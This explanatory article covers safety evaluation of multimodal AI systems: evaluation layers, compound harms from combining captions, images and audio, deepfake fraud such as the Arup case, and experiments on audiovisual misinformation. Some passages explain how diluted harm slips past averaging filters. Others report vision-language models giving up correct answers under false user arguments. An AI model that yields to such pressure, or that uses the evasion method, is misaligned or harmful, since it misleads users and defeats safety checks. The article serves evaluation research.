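# Why multimodal AI systems need safety evaluation beyond text: compound risks and the persuasiveness of audiovisual misinformation

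## What is a multimodal AI system, and how is its safety tested?

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one modality, or form of information, such as text, images, audio or video. Companies and researchers check these systems with safety evaluations, which are tests or studies that measure how likely a system is to cause harm, or how much harm it causes. Most of these evaluations were developed for systems that only wrote text. Since at least 2023, some researchers have argued that text tests are not enough, partly because words, pictures and sound can combine to cause harm that none would cause alone, and partly because people may believe a false claim more readily when they can see and hear it. Not all experiments have supported the claim that seeing and hearing something makes people more likely to believe it.

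### What current systems take in and produce

An input modality is a form of data that a system accepts, and an output modality is a form that it produces. If someone photographs a dashboard warning light and asks what it means, the inputs are an image and text, and the output is text. Someone else might type a description of a harbour master reading out a storm warning and get a video of him speaking, with audio. With the photograph, the worry is that the system will misread the picture, or will comply with a dangerous request because part of it is in the image. With the video, the worry is how it will affect the people who watch it.

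In late 2026, the leading general-purpose models accept several modalities and answer in one. Google's Gemini 4 models take text, images, video and audio and return text, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output for the company's flagship model as of September 2026. That model can also call a separate image-generation tool, so a product built on it may show users images that the model did not generate. Testing only the model would then miss those images.

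Video generators produce richer output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. The model can also change what people say in existing footage, but in May 2026 Google DeepMind was withholding that function while it worked out how to release it safely. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a later version that generates and edits 15-second clips. OpenAI introduced a comparable generator, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and withdrew it as a product in April 2026.

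### Three layers of safety evaluation

Evaluators cannot directly measure misinformation, meaning false or misleading content whatever the intent behind it. They have to pick a risk, choose something observable to stand in for it, measure that, and then judge the result against some idea of what is safe enough. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2023) describes this sequence and points out that each step involves value judgements as well as technical ones. The report is mainly about where to take the measurements. It borrows from safety engineering the idea that once software and people interact freely, checking every component separately is not enough to check the whole. It therefore proposes evaluating a system at the layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact, each of which takes in more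 of the system's surroundings than the last.

Suppose someone asks a video generator for a news clip in which the mayor of a real city announces that the tap water is poisoned. The water is safe, and the mayor made no such announcement. The clip would be a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

At the capability layer, testers test the system by itself. They send it this request and many variants, and count how often it produces the clip instead of refusing. They can use a benchmark (a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule), human raters, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful output from the system. They also need to know how convincing the clip is. Factual accuracy is a poor guide to this because, as Weidinger and colleagues observe, a video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead hardly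 anyone. Automated fidelity scores, which measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, have drawn criticism for matching human judgements of quality poorly.

A system that makes the clip every time has shown a capability. To learn whether anyone would fall for the clip, researchers test at the human interaction layer by showing it to people. They study whether viewers think the announcement is real, whether they stop drinking the water, and whether a visible "AI-generated" label helps, including for those who already distrust the mayor. Weidinger and colleagues insist on human participants for this work, and in 2023 they considered simulated ones too untried to support serious decisions. Tight control over what participants see makes causes easier to isolate but the setting less like life, and participants tend to come from rich, educated, industrialised societies.

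The systemic impact layer covers effects on the city and, more broadly, on the public's shared sources of information. Researchers would track how far the clip spreads, whether newspapers and the water company correct it in time, and whether residents distrust the next genuine announcement, which could be the more lasting damage. Weidinger and colleagues suggest tracking public trust in media and the prevalence of synthetic content. Much of this evidence appears only after a system is widely used, when it is hard to trace a change to one cause and late to alter the design. Forecasts and staged releases can provide some of it earlier.

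Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, and the layers overlap. A red teamer who records how much effort it took to get the mayor clip tests the system's defences and also learns something about how hard a malicious user would find it. But different people tend to do the work at each layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, give the main responsibility for capability tests to model developers, for human interaction to those who build applications on the models, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside parties. A company could therefore test its video generator's capabilities thoroughly and still know little about how the videos affect viewers.

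Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) keep the same division for misinformation in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Evaluators can judge factual accuracy from a model's output, but they need studies with people to measure believability and studies of wider systems to see how content spreads. They add that findings from deployed systems should inform the earlier tests. For instance, if residents overlooked the label on the mayor clip, testers would have a reason to check the visibility of labels before the next release.

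### What experiments on misinformation measure

Most of the evidence on whether video misleads people more than text comes from the human interaction layer. The experiments there differ in what they measure, but four outcomes recur.

| Outcome | What it is | What a researcher might ask about the mayor clip |
|---|---|---|
| Believability | How far people think that a depicted event took place | Did the mayor make this announcement? |
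| Credibility | How accurate or trustworthy people rate a message | How accurate is this information about the water? |
| Persuasion | Change in attitudes, intentions or behaviour that a message causes | Will you drink tap water this week? (compared with people who did not see the clip) |
| Sharing | Passing a message on, or being willing to | Would you forward this to a friend? |

Believing that a video is real is different from being persuaded by it, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a fake video shows a mayor warning that the tap water is unsafe. One viewer is certain that the mayor gave the speech, but she has long thought him a scaremonger and keeps drinking the water. Her neighbour suspects that the video is fake but buys bottled water to be safe. A third person forwards the clip to friends as a joke. If an experiment finds that people believe video more than text, we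 still don't know whether video changes more minds.

Experiments also use different scales, and to compare them researchers often express a difference between groups in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. An effect in SD units is then

effect = (average of the video group − average of the text group) ÷ SD

Suppose participants rate the credibility of a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who watched a video average 54, those who read a text average 50, and the standard deviation (SD) is 20. The effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 SD. Another team uses a scale from 1 to 7 and finds averages of 4.3 and 4.0 with an SD of 1.5, which is also 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap almost entirely. The average video viewer gives a higher rating than about 58% of the text readers, and a randomly chosen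 video viewer gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen text reader about 56% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Detecting small effects requires large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 SD at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group. For 0.1 SD, the number is about 1,570. Weidinger and colleagues warn that small studies may overlook harms that matter once millions of people are exposed, so a finding of "no difference" from fifty people per group is weak evidence that there is none. Outcomes measured in SD also aren't interchangeable, so we can infer little from a 0.2 SD difference in credibility about how many people stopped drinking the water.

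### The 2023 argument for testing beyond text

Weidinger and colleagues write that combinations of modalities can create new risks as well as compound effects. They give the example of misinformation, citing Hameleers and colleagues (2020) for the finding that it was "more compelling" in audiovisual form than in text. They add that systems spanning several modalities may be easier to attack, because such systems have fewer safeguards and researchers have explored their weaknesses less. They conclude that evaluations must cover modalities other than text, as well as combinations of modalities.

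Three premises are at work here, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The combination premise is that combining modalities can create harm or make it worse. Examples are enough to establish that it can create harm. Weidinger and Isaac note that a harmless description of an animal becomes harmful when someone applies it to a photograph of a person. One clear case like this proves that such harms are possible, though it does not show how common they are. Experiments on persuasion are not needed to establish this possibility and could not refute it.

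The persuasion premise is that misinformation works better on people in audiovisual form. Only studies with people can test this, and it matters which outcome they measure, because evidence for one outcome does not carry over to the others. Weidinger and colleagues variously describe audiovisual misinformation as more compelling, more readily believed, more credible, and faster to spread online. "Compelling" could refer to believability, credibility, sharing or persuasion.

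This premise also does not establish the point it is meant to illustrate. An experiment that compares a video with a text can show which has more effect, but not whether combining sound and picture adds anything beyond the effect of each alone. To test that, a researcher would need additional groups who only hear the mayor or only see him. The video could have more effect simply because speech has more effect than print, even if the pictures contribute nothing.

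The detection premise is that tests made for text fail to catch these harms. Weidinger and colleagues support it with a survey, which found that the great majority of existing evaluations covered only text output, and with the argument that transcribing a clip for a text test loses the tone of voice and the speaker's identity. In the mayor's case, the transcript would still contain the false claim about the water, but it would not show that the system had copied a real official's voice. Running text tests and multimodal tests on the same systems and comparing the results would check the premise directly.

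The conclusion does not depend equally on all three premises. If the persuasion premise were false, and a fake video moved people no more than a fake article, the combination and detection premises would still give developers reason to test combined outputs, since harassment by caption does not depend on persuading anyone. However, the share of effort spent on misinformation should change. If the combination premise were false, testing each modality separately would be enough. If the detection premise were false because text tests already caught the same dangerous outputs, new capability tests would add little, but studies of how viewers respond would be as necessary as before.

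## How can harmless parts combine into a harmful whole?

The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment beside one of a group of people. Weidinger and colleagues give this example along with one of misinformation, in which someone pairs a harmless video of a military training exercise with audio describing the invasion of a country. A moderator who checked only the caption, only the photograph or only the footage would have no reason to remove anything. Both are compound risks, meaning risks that combining modalities creates or increases.

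The harm arises because each part fills in what the other leaves unclear. The word "these" could refer to anything until the reader looks at the photograph. Footage of tanks crossing a field doesn't show when or why they are moving, so viewers learn this from the audio and may then treat the footage as proof that the audio is right. Ambiguous words work similarly. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme whose caption contains the word "blast". Readers take the word to mean a good time if the picture shows friends dancing at a party, but an explosion if it shows a man in traditional dress, which turns the meme into a racist joke.

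### Composed, diluted and full harm

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) classifies harmful combinations by their number of harmful parts. Its benchmark contains 11,024 harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines at least two of four inputs: text, an image, audio and a video. A request has n parts, of which k would be harmful alone.

| Class | Parts harmful alone | Example with a caption and a picture (n = 2) |
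|---|---|---|
| Composed harm | k = 0 | "These smell bad" over an ordinary photograph of a group of people |
| Diluted harm | 0 < k < n | A racial slur over a photograph of a sunset |
| Full harm | k = n | A racial slur over a degrading caricature |

In diluted harm, the harmless parts hide the harmful ones. Someone might send a video generator a recorded threat against a neighbour, along with a birthday photograph, a clip of a sunny street and some cheerful written instructions. A filter might score each part from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), average the scores and block anything above 0.5. If the recording scores 0.9, the filter would block it when sent alone. But if each of the other parts scores 0.1, adding the photograph lowers the average to 0.5, and the request gets through. With all four parts the average is 0.3, although the threat is as serious as before. A filter that checks only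 text would also miss the threat, because the written instructions are harmless.

Blocking a request if any part fails a separate check would deal with this example. It would not catch composed harm, where every part passes, and it would block some combinations that are harmless as a whole, such as a documentary in which a historian plays a racist speech to condemn it. (Jiang and colleagues' classes exclude the documentary because they cover only combinations that are harmful as a whole.) A safeguard therefore has to judge both the parts and the whole. Jiang and colleagues count composed and diluted harm among the persistent weaknesses of current safeguards.

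The benchmark contains 1,450 requests with composed harm, 7,224 with diluted harm and 2,350 with full harm. These numbers don't indicate what people actually upload, because the researchers built the requests themselves and tried to balance the possible combinations of harmful and harmless parts. Most of those combinations are diluted, including two of the four possible with two parts and fourteen of the sixteen possible with four parts.

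The value of k also depends on how a tester divides the material. The invasion video is a case of composed harm if the training footage and its soundtrack count as two parts, but if the finished video counts as a single part, that part is itself harmful. Jiang and colleagues keep audio and video separate, and had three experts check each part alone as well as the complete request. Some of the benchmark's requests also split an event into fragments that are harmless alone and become harmful only when combined in order.

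### Why separate scores miss a swapped caption

Composed harm needs a different kind of check, not just a more accurate version of the old one, as a small example shows. Suppose floods have hit two cities, A and B. There is an authentic clip of the flooded streets in each city, and two true captions read "Flooding in city A this morning" and "Flooding in city B this morning".

Two posts each pair a clip of a different city with an accurate caption. If an editor swaps the clips, both posts become false, even though the clips and captions have not changed. The swapped posts are out-of-context media, meaning authentic images or footage presented as showing a different event, place or time.

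The first rule to consider is "flag the post if any part is flagged". To catch the false post, which pairs caption A with clip B, the checker must flag caption A or clip B. But caption A also appears in a true post with clip A, and clip B appears in a true post with caption B, so flagging either part also flags a true post. If the checker flags neither, it misses the false post.

A more flexible checker might give every caption and clip a suspicion score, add the two scores for each post, and flag the post if the sum is above a threshold. For example, caption A might score 0.2, caption B 0.3, clip A 0.4 and clip B 0.1.

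| Caption | Clip | The post is | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | true | 0.6 |
| B | B | true | 0.4 |
| A | B | false | 0.3 |
| B | A | false | 0.7 |

Catching both false posts requires a threshold below 0.3, which also flags both true posts. A threshold of 0.65 flags one false post and misses the other. Changing the scores would not let any threshold separate the false posts from the true ones, because both pairs use the same two captions and the same two clips, so the sums for each pair add up to the same total (1.0 here).

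The general proof takes two lines. Write a and b for the scores of the captions, x and y for the scores of the clips of A and B, and t for the threshold. A checker that gets all four posts right must satisfy

a + y > t and b + x > t (it flags both false posts)

a + x ≤ t and b + y ≤ t (it passes both true posts)

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a + b + x + y > 2t, and adding the two in the second gives a + b + x + y ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold works.

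The result also covers averages, since an average is a sum divided by two, and weighted sums, since the scores can include the weights. Training a better caption or clip model doesn't help if the checker only adds the two models' scores. Such a checker can get at most three of the four posts right, so a system could score 75% on a test built from examples like these without ever comparing a caption with a clip.

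A checker that compares the caption with the clip can get all four posts right. It can assign +1 to a caption or clip about city A and −1 to one about city B, then multiply the two numbers. The true posts give +1 and the false posts give −1. In practice, the hard part is finding out which city a clip shows. The checker might recognise a bridge or a shop sign, but flooded streets can look much alike, and then it would need information from outside the post, such as an earlier upload of the same clip.

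### Hateful Memes, an early test of composed harm

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset that researchers at Facebook AI designed around examples a system could not classify from the words or the picture alone. The paper illustrates the idea with insults milder than the dataset's real contents. "Love the way you smell today" is friendly on its own but insulting over a picture of a skunk, and "look how many people love you" turns nasty over a picture of a tumbleweed in an empty landscape.

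In the example from Weidinger and colleagues, "these smell bad" is harmless over a picture of a skunk but abusive over a picture of a group of people. The first meme's caption, "love the way you smell today", is an insult over the skunk but harmless over the people. The pattern is the same as with the floods, and no sum of a caption score and a picture score can sort all four memes correctly.

Kiela and colleagues started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and non-memes left 162,000, and further filtering left about 46,000. They dropped memes containing slurs, because those are hateful whatever the picture. Annotators then rebuilt memes using licensed stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and other annotators rated how hateful the results were. The work averaged 27 minutes per meme in the final set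 of 10,000.

For hateful memes, the annotators also looked for harmless counterparts, called benign confounders. They replaced only the picture or only the text, changing as little as possible, until the meme was no longer hateful. For example, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". This procedure also tests whether the harm comes from the combination. If no replacement text makes a meme harmless, the picture is hateful by itself. If no replacement picture makes it harmless, the text is probably hateful by itself, though the annotators may have failed to find a suitable picture. In almost all the memes with only one hateful part, that part was the text.

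In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when their image and text are combined, 10% have a part that is hateful alone, 40% are harmless counterparts and 10% are other harmless memes. Half the memes are hateful, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Kiela and colleagues measured the 2020 results below, and the later results come from *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

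| What classified the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture-only model, 2020 | 52.7% |
| Text-only model, 2020 | 62.8% |
| Average of a text score and a picture score, 2020 | 63.2% |
| Best model that processed text and picture together, 2020 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, without training for the task, 2026 | 63.4% |
| The same model after specialised training, 2026 | 83.5% |
| Trained human annotators, 2020 | 84.7% |

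Adding a picture score to the text score raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. The flood example would lead us to expect this, but the proof does not fully explain it. A sum can handle a single hateful meme and its two counterparts. For example, the skunk and the friendly sentence could score one point each, the roses and the neutral sentence could score zero, and any total above 1.5 would be flagged. Sums fail when the same parts recur in other combinations, as with the two skunk captions. Another 2020 system fed both parts into a shared network that could in principle compare them, but it reached only 61.5%. The ability to compare the parts was evidently not enough, because the system also had to learn which comparisons mattered.

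Facebook AI then ran a public competition with a new set of test memes. The best entry scored 0.845, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020). This score is the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen hateful meme as more hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it isn't comparable with the human accuracy of 84.7%. DrivenData, which hosted the competition, reports in *Hateful Memes* that the winning entries reached 70–75% accuracy.

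By 2026 a specialised system had come within 1.2 points of the annotators, a gap small enough to be chance. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on background knowledge about the memes, such as the historical events behind them, then on the labels, and then on the cases in which it was least certain. Training on the labels alone brought it to 75.6%, and adding the background stage before the labels raised this to 81.9%. So part of the difficulty is knowing what a picture or phrase alludes to, although the background texts also explained how the words and picture worked together, so the two effects are hard to separate.

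General-purpose models without such training do less well. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many, reached 75.8% using a method that needs no training on labelled memes. Xu and colleagues left out closed commercial models because their safety filters might block very hateful memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several such models on a different collection, HarMeme. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% of 354 memes correctly. Newer models have since appeared, and with so few memes the margin of error is about four points either way. Still, these results suggest that in early 2026 a capable general model could not simply replace a specialised one.

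### How fakes corroborate one another

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several other people. He put his doubts aside because the others looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How a deepfake CFO scammed a company out of $25M*. Kong reported in *'Everyone looked real'* that he was the only real person on the call.

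Over about a week, an Arup employee made 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, or $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup confirmed to Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, "that fake voices and images were used".

The fraudsters did not need to hold a convincing conversation because the call involved no real interaction with the employee. Police believed they had made the video in advance from public clips and recordings of the financial officer, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the territory's legislature that describes the case without naming Arup. The fake officer gave his instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters continued by instant message. Police also said the group had used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the fraud more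 credible, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*.

Here the parts made one another more believable. To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that after the strange message the employee puts the chance that the request is genuine at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. On the call he sees a familiar face, hears a familiar voice and recognises his colleagues. He thinks each of these signs is five times as likely in a genuine meeting as in a fraud. If the signs are independent, he should multiply the odds by five three times, which gives 125 to 4, or a probability of about 97%.

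But the signs are not independent if the people who faked the face could also fake the voice and the colleagues. In the extreme case, where anyone able to fake one can fake all three, the three signs together are no stronger evidence than one. The odds are then 5 to 4, or a probability of about 56%. The numbers are invented, but anyone used to a world in which faking a whole meeting was nearly impossible is at real risk of treating the signs as independent. The call to head office worked because it was an independent check, since the fraudsters had no control over who answered.

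The Arup case is good evidence that this can happen, but weak evidence of how much each element contributed. The employee doubted the written message but stopped doubting after the call, so the call probably mattered. But he met the faces, voices and colleagues all at once, so nobody can tell whether a phone call from the financial officer alone would have been enough. Fraud also doesn't depend on video. In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said ordinary phishing email was still one of the top methods of attack.

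*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a case in which US prosecutors allege that three people used AI to imitate the voices or images of company executives. The impersonators allegedly asked staff, usually in accounts departments, to help with a confidential deal and to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on it too. One of the accused then allegedly played the lawyer, using a handwritten script designed to stop the victims from discussing the deal with their colleagues. If the allegations are true, the scheme gave each victim a second source that seemed independent, and discouraged the conversations most likely to expose the fraud.

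Counting harmful parts does not capture this mechanism. A cloned voice that orders a secret transfer is already fraudulent without a face, and so is a fake face that gives the same order in subtitles. The count k therefore places the Arup call close to full harm, and a perfect check of each part would have caught it. Combining the parts probably made the fraud more likely to succeed, though it did not create the harm.

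### When text contradicts a picture

Combining images and text can also mislead an AI system. A vision-language model takes both as input and answers in text. If the text contradicts the image, the model may rely on the wrong one, even when the image is clear.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*. They took 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had another AI model write messages arguing for it. For example, one picture shows several birds, with the highest in flight, and the messages said that this bird was sitting. One message only insisted on it, another gave a false argument about the bird's posture and the lack of motion blur, a third claimed expertise in image processing, and a fourth appealed to feelings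 of calm.

After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. It was lowest after false arguments, at 43.5%, and highest after emotional appeals, at 61.5%. Accuracy varied far more between models than between kinds of message. GPT-4o mini was right 16.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.6%. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time or more after three of the four kinds of message, but only 26.4% of the time after plain insistence.

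Whether the models trusted text over pictures is less certain. The user supplied the false text during a conversation, so some models may have been giving in to an insistent person. If the same models abandoned correct answers to text-only questions just as often, the image would have little to do with the failure. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and companies have since released several generations of newer models. The results show that this failure was common in models from around 2025, but not how common it is now.

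This failure could let the swapped flood posts through, because catching one requires noticing that the clip shows city B while the caption names city A. A model that relies on the caption to identify the city in the clip would describe it as city A, find that the two agree and pass the post. It would make the same mistake as a checker with access to only one part, despite having both. A chatbot could also make this mistake when someone shares a photograph and asks whether it shows what a post claims.

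### What a picture adds

Images can also make harm worse without contradicting text or combining with it. Weidinger and colleagues note that violent or sexually explicit material has a greater "shock factor" in an image than in text. Most people would rather read that a man was injured than look at the wound. Because this effect involves only one modality, a developer can look for it by testing images alone.

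Pictures also have to be specific where text can stay vague. The word "wedding" doesn't specify the clothes, the building or the religion, but an image generator has to fill in all of these details. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a system can hedge or offer several possibilities more easily in text than in an image. For example, a chatbot can write that wedding customs vary, but a single image of a wedding shows only one set.

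Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning* reports that when researchers asked DALL-E 2, an early image generator, for photographs of a chief executive or a computer programmer, annotators perceived nobody in the results as female. When Stable Diffusion, another early system, was asked for a nurse or a housekeeper, they perceived nobody as male. None of the requests mentioned sex. A system asked for images of a wedding might also show only Western ones.

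A single picture of a male programmer is harmless, but a stereotype appears when many such pictures are viewed together. A tester who scored them one by one would miss it, even if each picture were tested with its caption. Microsoft notes that some representational harms, meaning depictions that cast some social groups as inferior or less worthy of attention, become apparent only when inputs and outputs are considered together, or across many outputs.

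When misinformation is generated as video, the details the generator has to invent can look like evidence. A written rumour that the mayor has declared the tap water poisoned can omit where he spoke, who was there and how he sounded. A video generator has to fill in such details, perhaps with a flag, a worried official beside him and a grave tone of voice. A viewer who recognises the council chamber in the video may take it as a sign that the announcement happened, even if the person who requested the clip never mentioned a council chamber.

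## Is misinformation with pictures or video believed more than text?

Misinformation with pictures or video is sometimes believed more than text, but usually not by much. People are somewhat more likely to believe an event happened when they watch it than when they read about it. When researchers instead ask people whether a false message is accurate, some experiments find that people believe it more with a picture or video, and others find no difference. These experiments mostly used material that people had filmed, photographed or edited without AI.

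### Why seeing might lead to believing

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar offered the best-known explanation in 2008. His MAIN model is named after four features of digital media (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability), each of which he proposes can trigger mental shortcuts for deciding what to trust. Modality triggers the realism heuristic. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) uses this heuristic to explain that people might trust video because it resembles the real world more closely than text does. The heuristic predicts that people will find audio more credible than text, and video more credible than audio. It should also have less influence on people who care about the subject, because they have more reason to examine what the message says.

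Another explanation is that video takes less effort to process. People tend to judge information as true when it is easy to process, and psychologists call this ease fluency. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, suggest that video may feel more believable for this reason. If so, short, simple wording should narrow the gap between text and video, and blurred or clumsily cut video should lose some of its advantage.

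The evidence on fluency is mixed. In *Visualizing pathogens*, people rated realistic pictures of pathogens as more credible than schematic ones, as the realism heuristic predicts. But they also gave higher ratings to pictures with shapes that were hard to process, the opposite of what fluency predicts. Neither property made the text beside the picture more credible. A picture also may not make a message easier to take in, because readers have to divide their attention between the two, as *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* notes.

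Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, start from nearly the opposite idea. They argue that sound and moving pictures take up so much attention that viewers have little left for checking the claim, so they rely on the realism heuristic. Both accounts predict that people will believe video more than text, so credibility ratings can't show which is right. A memory test might, because overloaded viewers should remember less of the video's content.

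Vividness could also matter. Concrete details help people imagine an event, and people are more likely to accept a concrete statement than an abstract one. "A man fed plastic sheets into a machine and grains of rice came out" should therefore be easier to believe than "some rice is fake". If vividness is the cause, a detailed written description should have much of the effect of a video.

A picture may make a claim more believable without providing any evidence for it. In 2012 the psychologist Eryn Newman and her colleagues reported that people more often accepted a claim when a related photograph appeared beside it. One claim used in this line of research, that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, appeared with a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts, which gives no information about their evolution. In later experiments, published in 2015, the effect disappeared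 when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. The photographs may therefore have worked by making some claims feel easier to process than others seen alongside them. If so, almost any related image would make a false post more believable to readers who also see posts without images.

People tend to remember pictures better than words, and Chadwick, in *New article*, lists this "picture superiority effect" among the reasons to worry about fake video. He adds that familiar material feels easy to process, whether or not it is true. Weikmann and her co-authors also cite research in which doctored photographs gave people false memories, sometimes even when the doctoring was poor. Any advantage pictures gain through memory might be larger after a week than in the first minute, but in the main experiments below, people were questioned immediately after seeing the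 material.

### What a still image adds to a false post

*A picture paints a thousand lies?* (Hameleers, Powell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people find a false post more credible when it includes a picture. In the study, 1,404 people in the United States rated the credibility of false tweets about school shootings and refugees. Some saw only the text, and others saw the same text with a picture. Participants found the tweets with a visual "slightly more credible", whether they appeared to come from CNN or from an ordinary citizen. Some participants also saw a correction from a fact-checking organisation, which helped to counter the misinformation.

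The study that Weidinger and colleagues cited in 2023 for their claim about audiovisual misinformation used still images. Ganapini (2020), in *Research summary*, describes the study's tweets as either text alone or text with an image. The participants didn't watch a video or hear a recording, so their ratings cannot support that claim. They support the narrower claim that a picture can make a false tweet a little more credible.

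According to *The Use of Non-verbal Displays in Framing COVID-19 Disinformation in Europe*, the image made a difference for the topic of refugees and terrorism but not for the other topic. Because the two topics gave different results, it is hard to tell whether an image would make a difference for other subjects.

*The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* (2025), a later experiment on climate change, found no effect of images. It had 1,008 participants in the United States and India. Most read false tweets, including one that denied coral reefs were in trouble and another that blamed wildfires on "solar discs". These were attributed to either an invented citizen or an invented outlet called Dissenter News, and were shown with or without an out-of-context image. The rest of the participants read accurate tweets from Reuters.

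Adding an image to false tweets changed their average credibility rating by −0.007 points (standard error 0.082) among the 812 people who saw them, according to the supplement to *Effects of Disinformation by Ordinary Citizens and Alternative Media*. That effect is close to zero, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to +0.13 SD. Participants had noticed the images, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the tweets' source. Participants rated the tweets about 0.25 points (0.2 SD) lower when they came from Dissenter News than from an ordinary citizen.

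These results conflict less than they seem to. If the images in the 2020 experiment added 0.1 SD, Hameleers and colleagues could fairly call the difference slight, and the climate experiment could not rule out an effect that small. *Media Modalities and the Spread of Fake News* (2025) is also consistent with a small effect. It assigned 456 people to see false climate posts as text, an image with text or a video with text, and found no significant difference in perceived accuracy between text alone and an image with text. But with roughly 150 people per group, an experiment can easily miss a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Together, the three studies suggest that a still image adds little to the credibility of a false post, and perhaps nothing on some subjects.

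### What happens when video replaces text

Video had a larger effect in India, where false rumours on WhatsApp had contributed to mob killings. Sundar and his co-authors took three false stories from websites that debunk viral videos. One showed a man feeding plastic sheets into a machine that appeared to turn them into rice. In another, villagers undressed a door-to-door clothes seller, found weapons taped to his body and declared him a terrorist, though he was apparently planning to harm a former girlfriend. The third was a recording of the politician Arvind Kejriwal asking for votes, slowed down so that he seemed drunk.

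The researchers turned each story into a text version and an audio version. Interviewers approached 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna and showed each person one version of one story as a WhatsApp message on a phone. Participants rated its credibility from 1 to 7, and later answered an open question about whether it was real or fake.

| Version | Average credibility (1–7) | Thought the story was real |
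|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.58 | 58% |
| Audio | 3.94 | 48% |
| Text | 3.87 | 33% |

The gap between the video and text ratings is about 0.4 standard deviations (the SD across the whole sample was 1.67). With only about 60 people per version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 SD. The share of people who thought the story was real was 25 percentage points higher for video than for text, give or take about 17 points.

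The realism heuristic predicts that credibility rises with each step from text to audio to video, but participants rated audio hardly more credible than text. The experiment had no group that watched silent video, so it can't show whether the effect of the pictures depended on the sound.

Some participants gave reasons that fit the heuristic well. One believed the rice story because "I saw the plastic rice being made in front of me". About 26% of those who watched a video gave its realism as a reason for belief, compared with 10% for audio and 15% for text. Far more people, over 70% in every format, pointed to earlier experience, such as having heard of other adulterated foods, so a video that shows what people already suspect gives them both reasons to believe it.

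The effect of video also depended on how much people cared about the issue. Participants with low involvement, who did not find the issue especially important or interesting, rated video the most credible version. Those with high involvement found text and audio more credible. Perceived realism accounted for video's advantage only in the low-involvement group. This fits Sundar's model, except that people who examine a message closely might be expected to rate all three versions alike rather than prefer text.

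This finding is uncertain because the researchers seem to have asked about involvement after showing the story, and involvement was closely correlated with credibility (0.75, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Someone who has just started believing that shops are selling plastic rice will naturally call the issue important. High involvement may therefore partly result from believing the story, which would make it a poor way to sort people before comparing the versions.

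*Media Modalities and the Spread of Fake News* gives the idea some independent support. Video with text seemed more accurate to participants in its experiment than text alone, though the difference was smaller among people who were more involved with climate change. The researchers attributed the effect to perceived diagnosticity, which is how useful people think the content is for deciding whether a claim is true.

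Both teams also measured willingness to share. In India, people were somewhat more willing to forward the video to their family (4.37 out of 7, against 3.58 for text), but a joint test of sharing with family, friends and others found no significant difference. The researchers had expected video to have a stronger effect in villages, where many of the mob killings took place, but did not find this.

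### Edited videos that were no more credible than text

Several experiments with political videos did not find that people believed misinformation more in video than in text. The experiments used out-of-context footage or cheapfakes, which are media altered with simple editing rather than AI. The slowed-down recording of Kejriwal is a cheapfake, as is an interview with half a sentence cut out.

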